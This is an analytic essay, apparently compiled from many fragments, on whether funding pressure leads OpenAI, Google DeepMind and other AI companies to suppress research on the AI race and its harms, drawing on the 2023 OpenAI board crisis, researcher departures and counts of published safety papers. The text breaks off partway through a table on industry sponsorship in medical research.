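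Toner defended the paper as an academic work about how hard it is for the public to understand what countries and companies intend to do with AI. Altman wrote that he and Toner were not "on the same page" about the damage.

He didn't mention investors in his reported reasons, and two of those reasons would make sense at a company without investors. Any organisation under investigation might worry about a director criticising it in print, and the paper came close to the subject of the FTC's investigation because it listed copyright among the complaints about OpenAI. His point about board members also reflects a common view that a director should raise criticism privately, or resign before making it public.

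Ilya Sutskever's testimony supports this reading. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, and he turned against Altman within weeks, so he had no obvious motive to take Altman's side. Yet he said in an October 2025 deposition that he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member to publish the article. He had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and had supported it at least at one point. He no longer remembered what the criticism was, only that the article praised Anthropic.

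The praise for Anthropic is harder to classify as a reason, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers, researchers and investors, and a chief executive could resent the comparison for any of those reasons. The New York Times also quoted only parts of the email, so Altman may have given other reasons in the rest.

In March, OpenAI had said in the GPT-4 system card that launching the model could speed up the race and that waiting would help, so the subject was not forbidden. In October, the criticism came from a director writing elsewhere, it made a rival look better, and OpenAI had a federal investigation to worry about. These differences are enough to explain why one analysis appeared under OpenAI's name and the other drew a reprimand. Money could also have been a reason, because OpenAI was by then arranging a large sale of employees' shares.

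### The paper's part in the board crisis

At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Three directors had left during 2023, and the remaining six couldn't agree on replacements. The six were Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the independent directors Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Removing anyone took a majority, or four votes. On 17 November Sutskever joined the three independent directors to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

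Toner says that Altman reacted to the paper by lying to other directors, as *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired* recounts, and that matters came to a head after it appeared (Fortune, 2024). The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises a similar account by Charles Duhigg of the New Yorker, whose unnamed source said that Altman had set directors against each other to force Toner out. This is plausible because Altman needed one more vote to remove her, even with Brockman and Sutskever on his side.

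Altman rejects the general charge. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't settle who was telling the truth. The review that OpenAI commissioned from a law firm doesn't settle it either. It concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI released no written report of it.

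If Toner is right, the paper was more of a trigger than a cause, because the directors had other, often older, reasons for distrust. In video testimony for the same trial, she said that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever confiding his own concerns (Fortune, 2026). At the independent directors' request, Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Another complaint dated from the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman had told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

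The directors also complained that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI had meant it as a low-key research release and had not expected the reaction. He said GPT-3.5 had been available for about eight months and the company had talked a lot with the board about its release plans. His defence may well be sincere, but it also suggests that nobody had seriously studied how the launch would affect competitors. If so, OpenAI has no pre-launch finding about that effect to withhold.

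Soon after the directors fired Altman, Toner denied that they had done so to slow OpenAI's work (Robison 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She had an interest in denying it, since many people had accused the board of recklessness. But the surviving documents support her account, because the memo is about honesty and management.

### The share sale and Altman's return

Investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's website, directors owed their duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors". But the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

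Microsoft and the investment firms Thrive, Tiger Global and Sequoia pressed for Altman's return. Investors drew up a list of possible new directors in case the board resigned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated the talks, and when they stalled he hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. On 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, because Altman could rebuild the company there with the staff who followed him.

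OpenAI's executives told the directors they were endangering the company's future. Toner answered that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission of benefiting humanity. Metz and colleagues reported her answer, and Sutskever later confirmed it under oath. She had a good legal case, but her argument was unlikely to persuade people who were about to sell their shares.

It is hard to tell how much the shares mattered to staff. A cancelled sale would have cost many of them a lot of money, but they had also just lost a popular chief executive, and the board had barely explained why. Sutskever signed the letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. He testified two years later that he had not been worried about losing his equity, but his recollection is weak evidence of what motivated the other 744 signatories.

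Altman was back as chief executive by the night of 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and the technology executive Bret Taylor joined the board. Taylor's name had reportedly been on the investors' list. Thrive's purchase of staff shares went ahead.

The investors' dispute with the board was over Altman's job. There is no public evidence that any of them objected to *Decoding Intentions*, or had heard of it before the crisis, so the episode is poor evidence that investors suppress findings about the race. It is much better evidence that legal independence gives a board little power when the investors and nearly all the staff oppose its decision. The directors had the formal right to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its valuation, but the one time they tested it, their decision lasted less than five days.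 Toner lost her seat because she had voted to fire Altman and he won, and the paper played at most an indirect part. Her removal might still have discouraged employees from publishing similar criticism.

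## Reported limits on publication at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A developer's own researchers are most likely to write critically about its part in the AI race, because they have access to its files. Since 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have complained about limits on what they may publish. Google doesn't depend on funding rounds, so its rules are a useful comparison with OpenAI's.

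### Miles Brundage's resignation

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and advised executives and the board on preparing for AI that rivals human abilities, resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, and reviewed its outputs "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

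Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes him as saying it was reasonable for companies to have some publishing constraints. He had helped write OpenAI's, but for him they had "become too much".

Brundage's account is good evidence that the constraints existed, because he spoke on the record and knew the rules as an insider. It is weaker evidence of what they kept from the public, because he didn't name any paper that OpenAI had stopped. He attributed the constraints to the company's prominence, and a prominent company has to consider regulators, courts and journalists as well as investors. OpenAI also closed a funding round that month, but only the timing links it to the constraints.

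Brundage also said that working at OpenAI had biased his research, according to Business Insider. This bias is closer to the self-censorship that university researchers described to Frickel and colleagues than to a limit imposed by reviewers, so looser review rules would not have fixed it.

OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage left and spread its staff across other teams. Fortune (2024) reported that the economic researchers moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, the company's first chief economist. About a year later, a member of Chatterji's team left with a complaint similar to Brundage's.

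### WIRED's report on the economic research team

In December 2025 the technology magazine WIRED, citing four anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy, such as by replacing workers. The sources said that at least two members of the economic research team had left. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September 2025. The sources did not name the other, and summaries of the story differ on how firmly they link that person's departure to the dispute over publishing.

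In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Other outlets reported a stronger charge. Gizmodo reported him as saying that the team was already "pretty much" an advocacy arm, and Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, changed the phrase to "propaganda arm". eWeek's version is milder, because a team facing such a tension could still do a good deal of honest work.

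Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, addressed the complaint in a Slack message that WIRED saw. "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them," he wrote. He argued that OpenAI is both a research institution and the leading company putting AI into the world, so people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". Landymore adds that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" and not only publish on hard subjects.

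Kwon may have meant only that researchers should propose remedies along with bad news, as policy institutes often do. But if researchers have to wait for a remedy that nobody has yet, they may publish a finding late or never, even though no manager has forbidden it.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Both sides could be right, because a larger team can publish more papers and still avoid some subjects.

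Kwon's message is the best evidence in the story because it is a company document from a named executive. It confirms that OpenAI's leaders had views about how staff should handle unwelcome subjects, but not that they stopped a paper. None of the accounts identifies a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. The evidence about Meta's Project Mercury is stronger in this respect because the court filing describes a particular experiment and its results.

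Landymore suggests that money was the motive. He points to OpenAI's investment deals and its reported plans for an IPO at a $1 trillion valuation, and writes that the company has "billions of reasons" to hold back bad findings. This is his inference, and neither Kwon nor Cunningham mentions investors in the reported passages.

Political motives fit the reported facts at least as well as financial ones. Gizmodo notes that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who became known for handling political scandals for President Clinton. The White House was also hostile to pessimism about AI at the time. Its adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of white-collar work. Amodei gave those warnings even though Anthropic,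 like OpenAI, relied on funding rounds.

Research on job losses may not hurt a developer's fundraising. If AI can do a large share of paid work, the market for it is enormous, so an investor might take a forecast of mass unemployment as a sign of high future sales. In the month Cunningham left, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark that tests models on tasks people do in real jobs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic with no reason to flatter OpenAI, wrote in *Import AI 429* that it had "extremely significant implications" for the economy (Clark, 2025).

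Forecasts of job losses from AI can alarm investors, though. In early 2026, Citrini Research described a spiral in which AI eliminates white-collar jobs and the economy declines as a result. According to Morningstar, the report shook markets. OpenAI's managers could therefore have had a financial reason to be cautious about research on job losses, at least when a study predicted harm to the companies that buy AI as well as to their employees.

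### What the team published before and after

OpenAI had published uncomfortable estimates about jobs well before this dispute. In 2023 some of its researchers co-wrote a paper, later published in *Science*, estimating that language models could affect at least half the tasks of roughly 19% of American workers.

By late 2025 the economic team's best-known results were more positive. A September report presented people's use of ChatGPT as creating economic value, and a later one found that AI saved workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. An economist who had worked with OpenAI told WIRED anonymously that the company increasingly published work that glorified its own technology. Landymore found the September report suspiciously glowing. But Cunningham co-wrote it, according to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*. Presumably he thought the report was sound, and his complaint was more about which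 subjects the team could study.

In April 2026, four months after WIRED's story, OpenAI published a study of job losses. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorted 921 American occupations using three measures:

- **Exposure** is how much of the work AI can do. The measure comes from the 2023 paper.
- **Human necessity** is whether the law, personal trust or physical tasks still require a person. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 made this judgement for each occupation.
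- **Demand elasticity** is how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper. GPT-5.4 estimated the response to a 10% price cut over two to three years.

The numbers of jobs below apply Richmond's percentages to the 147.9 million jobs in those occupations.

| Category | Share of jobs | Approximate number | Why a job falls here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 27 million | AI can do much of the work, little requires a person, and extra demand may not make up for it |
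| Will reorganise | 24% | 35 million | The work still requires people, but demand grows too little to keep all of them busy |
| Grows with AI | 12% | 18 million | Lower prices bring in enough new demand |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68 million | The measures don't point clearly to one outcome |

The first two categories, where employment could fall, cover 42% of jobs, or about 62 million. Journalists mostly reported the 18% figure. Axios headlined its article *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), and Morningstar wrote that "just 18%" of jobs were at relatively high risk. OpenAI had encouraged this reading. Chatterji warned in the introduction against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run effect, and called the transition "a force we can shape, not simply observe", which is close to Kwon's point about agency.

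Reassuringly, unemployment had risen less among workers in the highest-risk jobs than among those in the category with less immediate change. But people used ChatGPT about three times as much for the work of the highest-risk jobs as for the work of jobs facing less immediate pressure, and Richmond accepted that automation might eventually outpace any growth in demand. A report like this could come from a company softening a bad result or from an economist with mixed results. The demand estimates deserve the most scrutiny, because Richmond calls them rough indicators and an outsider using different estimates could move millions of jobs from one row of the table to another.

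The report is also an imperfect test of WIRED's story. By April, OpenAI knew that people were watching for signs of censorship, so the report can't show what the company would have published if nobody had complained.

OpenAI has kept publishing since then, so Friedlander's claim about expansion looks right. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concern tasks from another occupation, and OpenAI followed this up in September with *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026). In November, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork reported that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets (results in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*). The most useful release for a sceptic may be the usage data published with OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), which cover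 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Outside economists can use these data to reach conclusions that OpenAI might not like.

OpenAI's research and advocacy are still closely connected. Its website lists the September study under "Global Affairs", which is Lehane's department. Its policy newsletter, in *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), used Richmond's categories to report that workers in high-risk jobs were no more worried about losing them than most other workers. The website heading is weak evidence that the department controls the research, but it is consistent with Cunningham's description of a team with two purposes.

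In June 2026, OpenAI also began offering outside economists a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to usage data under a confidentiality agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers keep control of design and analysis but must coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path", which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are normal for anyone working with company data, but "appropriate context" could mean anything from adding a footnote to rewriting a conclusion.

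By August OpenAI had chosen its first group, and its collaborators page lists 14 projects by academics at Chicago, Yale, Berkeley and elsewhere. Because these academics have jobs and reputations outside the company, some of them would probably speak up if the review blocked or distorted a paper, as far as the confidentiality agreement allowed. Their experience will be better evidence than more anonymous complaints.

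### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google has financed its AI build-out with a smaller share of debt than the other giant cloud companies, partly because of its cash flow, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). That cash also let DeepMind's scientists pursue exploratory research with less worry about revenue.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper cited seven current and former research scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules required several approvals and placed a six-month embargo on certain papers, which the Financial Times described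 as "strategic" papers on generative AI.

Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that would reveal innovations competitors could exploit or make Google's Gemini models look bad. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* quotes the passage reporting this.

Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that the updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said the changes would spare researchers from working on papers the company was never going to approve, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. In these comments, neither disputed that the rules had become stricter.

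An obvious explanation for the embargo is that it keeps technical advances from competitors. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, and competitors built their businesses on it. A six-month delay also makes more sense for protecting a technical lead than for hiding embarrassing findings, because those would still be embarrassing when published.

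Secrecy is a weaker explanation for holding back papers that made Gemini look bad. DeepMind held back research showing that Google's models performed worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, but it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to impress its shareholders would have published the work on OpenAI's models. The Financial Times' source said managers feared that publishing it would look like a hostile tit-for-tat, which is a concern about reputation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it first gives the affected company time to fix them.

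The rules may have led some staff to leave Google. DeepMind used to add about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but now adds only about two, according to figures from the talent-data firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). The comparable 2025 figures were 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Zeki's researchers think stricter publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's attractions. This is plausible, but 60% of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and someone who mainly wanted freedom to publish would be unlikely to choose OpenAI. Competitors may instead have attracted them with better pay or more interesting work.

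DeepMind has also restricted what staff can say after they leave. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that employees in London were contesting contracts that banned them for life from criticising the company. Google said it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The researchers want it to change the older contracts too. Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem 'revelar a verdade sobre a IA'* (2026) reports that dozens of British staff had discussed the clause on an internal platform.

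InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026) reports that one employee thought the clause existed to intimidate people, and that another told the Post the public has a right to know about potential harms. Google might not be able to enforce the clause in court, but an employee who fears a lawsuit may keep quiet anyway. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) treats the clause as a form of censorship. The clause resembles the exit agreements that OpenAI gave up in 2024, so evidently a company can want such a promise even when it doesn't depend on its next funding round.

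### Google's "sensitive topics" review of 2020

Google had a similar dispute before the present AI race began. In December 2020, Reuters reported that the company had introduced a review for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying topics such as face analysis or software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation.

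According to internal correspondence reported by Reuters, a senior Google manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation software, the kind that chooses videos on YouTube. The manager added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. A draft had mentioned YouTube, but the researchers then removed all references to Google products. Reuters reported at least three cases in which Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light.

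In the same month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after managers objected to a paper she co-wrote on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Both episodes took place in Google's research division. DeepMind was then a separate part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and did not merge with Google's main AI laboratory until 2023.

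The recommendation paper is a documented example of a finding that was softened before publication. Its readers would have learned about the problems with recommendation software but not that Google's employees had YouTube in mind.

### How far the comparison goes

Google has restricted papers even though it doesn't depend on funding rounds. Concerns about secrecy and reputation explain most of what the Financial Times and Reuters described, and OpenAI also has many secrets and a reputation to protect. Some of what critics blame on OpenAI's fundraising would therefore probably happen even if it didn't need to raise money.

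The two companies' cases are only loosely comparable. In 2025 DeepMind's researchers complained about limits on papers about techniques and model performance, while OpenAI's complained about limits on economic research. An embargo on a new training method is weak evidence of how Google would treat a forecast of mass unemployment. The 2020 review is a better parallel because it covered research on social harm, but it dates from a time when much less money was at stake.

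Google also has shareholders to consider. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. A manager who remembered that might well hesitate to publish a paper showing that Gemini was worse than GPT-4. Comparing OpenAI with Google DeepMind is therefore more useful for isolating the effect of funding rounds than the effect of investors in general, because both companies have investors.

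Companies often have both competitive and financial reasons to limit what they publish, which makes the two motives hard to tell apart. In October 2026, Stan reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models. The companies said they were concerned about trade secrets, but both were about to raise money, so they also had a financial reason to avoid surprises. Keeping research private has become common across the industry, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, so there is no obvious company to use as a control.

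None of this rules out fundraising as an additional pressure on OpenAI. To measure it, researchers would want to know what share of proposed papers each company rejected, by subject, and how that share changed around funding rounds. Only the companies could compile those figures.

### From research on jobs to research on racing

None of the reported cases involves a withheld study of a company's own pace of AI development. WIRED's sources described limits on research about economic harm, and the Financial Times' sources described limits on research that could expose competitive secrets or weak products. Brundage's case comes closest, because his team studied how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, but he didn't say which topics he had struggled to publish on.

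A study of the AI race would probably be harder to get through review at OpenAI than a study of AI's effect on jobs. Governments would pay for most of the possible solutions to job losses, such as retraining and unemployment insurance. But if OpenAI's researchers found that its launches were making AI more dangerous, the obvious solution would be for OpenAI to launch more slowly. A researcher who had to offer a solution along with the finding would be asking the company to give up revenue. The people who guard trade secrets would probably object as well.

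On the other hand, OpenAI did publish its acceleration forecast in 2023, and its economists don't seem to avoid alarming subjects altogether. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs, research acceleration and recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors) among the subjects they study. Managers who wanted the team to avoid controversial subjects would probably not have approved that list.

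However, these subjects concern what AI does, and a team could study all of them without asking whether OpenAI should have delayed a launch. OpenAI's call for outside proposals lists ten areas of research, including market concentration and AI's effect on research and development. None covers whether OpenAI's launches make its rivals hurry. One innocent explanation is that the programme offers data on how people use OpenAI's products, which would reveal little about a rival's launch schedule. It seems more likely that nobody raised the question than that somebody turned down a project on it.

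The simplest kind of study of the AI race would examine whether deadlines cut safety testing, and data for it clearly exist. People familiar with the matter told Fortune that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, launched in May 2024. The public learned this from journalists' sources, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI proposed to study it.

Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His work there includes modelling recursive self-improvement, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes his and his colleagues' study of the feedback loops that could let AI speed up its own development. He no longer needs OpenAI's approval to publish, but he has lost access to the internal records he would need to study its launches.

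## What AI companies publish, counted across their papers

The complaints at OpenAI and Google DeepMind came from a few researchers, so they don't show what the companies publish overall. Others have tried to find that out by collecting company papers and sorting them by topic.

### Two counts of company papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical research on building AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. Each paper also had to appear on one of the companies' websites or have a first author who worked at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and sorted them into 11 categories.

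Two categories accounted for 50 of the 80 papers. Of these, 31 were about better ways of using human judgements to train models, and 19 were about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Ten more papers were about robustness to unusual inputs and nine were about safety evaluations. The other seven categories had 11 in total.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the larger count. It covers papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and adds Meta, Microsoft and six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers with terms such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. They added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, which brought the total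 to 9,439 papers.

A keyword search and then an OpenAI language model reduced these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. The model read each title and abstract and chose one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment, meaning getting models to act as people intend
- risks after release
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability
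- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Because many papers have authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. Counted this way, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578. The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety or reliability, about one in six compared with one in eight for the universities. But the companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release, while research on bias came mainly from universities.

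The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may have held back research for competitive reasons, and that its shift towards building products probably contributed. However, DeepMind's publication rules can't explain why output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

### Risks that appear after release

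Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for eight areas where released AI products could do serious harm. They found 67 company papers (4% of the company total) and 217 university papers (6% of the university total). Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers addressed behavioural risks, such as persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of these covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

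Six papers in five years is very few, but the companies also published less than half as much as the universities overall. The table shows each count divided by the total number of papers. The rates are approximate because the published counts are rounded.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
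| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Behavioural risks | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies and universities published on behavioural risks at almost the same rate. We would expect universities to publish much more if commercial pressure alone kept companies away from the subject. That explanation fits the misinformation figures better, since universities published on misinformation at nearly three times the companies' rate. Companies published most on accuracy, where research also makes their products more useful.

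The gap on behavioural risks remained in 2025. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences and found that papers on AI safety had grown from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. Only 10 of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Across the four years, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. They also found little attention to these threats in the technical reports and system cards of seven leading American and Chinese developers.

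### Why companies might avoid a topic

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and beliefs about existential risk. Companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down harm from their own products, and detailed records of that harm could help people sue them. The beliefs come from the founders of alignment research, many of whom thought the greatest danger was a future AI causing a catastrophe on its own. Researchers who think this tend to study the model itself and pay less attention to how current products affect users. Strauss and colleagues say this outlook spread through the companies and later reached universities.

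They inferred these causes from the pattern of papers and from public events, and did not test them against company records. The second cause also doesn't explain the lack of research on the AI race well, because people who worry about an AI catastrophe have a strong reason to study racing. Strauss and colleagues trace that outlook partly to Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*.

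Delaney and colleagues examined the commercial motives for each category of research, considering whether it would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human judgements does well on all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. This may be why it was the largest category.

The sample contained only one paper on "model organisms of misalignment", which are fairly simple AI systems that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. Publishing such work might alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. It could also make it easier to hold a company negligent after an accident, because the company would have known about the danger.

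Delaney and colleagues did not assess analysis in which a developer criticizes its own part in the AI race, but such work would probably do at least as badly by their criteria. It would not improve a product, and regulators or people suing the company could quote any finding that the company's launches made AI more dangerous. These drawbacks would apply even to a developer with no outside investors.

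Companies may still study a topic when their incentives to do so are weak. Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on model organisms despite the drawbacks, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company might continue it. They left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, partly because it was unclear how those values would affect which topics companies chose.

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations for the gap they found, and say that the list rests heavily on their own perception. Two of them, regulation and corporate incentives, overlap with Delaney and colleagues' criteria. They also suggest that researchers prefer threats that are easy to identify and problems where they expect quick progress. Hate speech, for example, can appear in a single reply, while dependence on a chatbot develops over many conversations. Finally, they argue that academics follow the industry's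 lead, which could explain why universities published so little on behavioural risks. This is plausible given that the average company paper in Strauss and colleagues' sample had 78 citations, compared with 22 for the average university paper.

### Race dynamics in the counts

Neither of the two studies of company papers had a category for race dynamics or for a company's own effect on the pace of AI development. Delaney and colleagues included only technical work, so they would have excluded a study of whether OpenAI's launches hurried its rivals. Strauss and colleagues would probably have put such a study under "policy and governance". Their category for risks after release covers how commercial incentives shape a company's products but doesn't mention release schedules.

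Strauss and colleagues would also have missed both 2023 analyses of OpenAI's part in the race. They excluded system cards, and OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecast in one. *Decoding Intentions* came from Georgetown, which was not among the six universities in their study.

Larger counts of conference papers don't necessarily help. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, but its measure of research on race is about ethnicity rather than the AI race.

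The best recent evidence comes from *Unmitigated?* (2026), in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues checked 539 corporate documents for 24 risks from AI. The documents came from the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900, and included an annual report from every company. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which covers racing between states as well as between developers. To be counted for a risk, a company only had to recognise publicly that the risk existed or was relevant.

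None of the 100 largest companies mentioned competitive dynamics. These companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged that AI could discriminate against people and two acknowledged misalignment, so most were willing to discuss some risks. The published estimate implies that one company in the random sample of smaller companies mentioned competitive dynamics.

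Experts take the risk from competitive dynamics much more seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who rated the same 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their scores after reading one another's comments. They placed competitive dynamics among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030. One participant changed their scores after concluding that developers cutting corners on safety could cause quite severe harm.

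Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that would harm the public. This would explain the silence whether or not a company relies on funding rounds, which Alphabet and Meta don't. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample, drawn up in December 2025, because neither had listed its shares by then. The study therefore can't show whether the two companies that most needed investors' money disclosed less than the rest.

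A company's documents can also omit a risk that its leaders address in public. Hassabis spoke publicly in favour of a conditional pause in January 2026, around the time Saeri and colleagues were gathering documents, yet they still counted Alphabet among the companies that did not acknowledge the risk.

### What a count leaves out

The most important omission from the count is unpublished work. When a company has published nothing on a question, the count can't show whether nobody raised the question or the company withheld a study.

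Companies also publish a great deal outside research papers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analysed 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 research publications. A count of papers can miss policy essays and system cards, where we would most expect a company to discuss its own conduct.

These counts can miss even published papers. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on safety when several AI systems interact, but they knew of relevant work by DeepMind, such as Melting Pot, a set of tests that measures how well AI systems cooperate. Their search missed such papers when, for example, the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack the full record of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, and the study credited OpenAI with 17,709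 in total.

Errors like these matter little in a category with hundreds of papers, but a lot for a subject on which a company might publish once in several years. A count also gives every paper the same weight, although the public would learn more about a developer's part in the race from one candid study of its own launches than from dozens of interpretability papers.

### How medical researchers measured the effect of funding

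In medicine, researchers have gone beyond counting topics and compared the results of studies with different sponsors. The best-known synthesis is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and four co-authors for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

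The main measure is a risk ratio, which here is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, if half of the other studies favoured the product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers compared |
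|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
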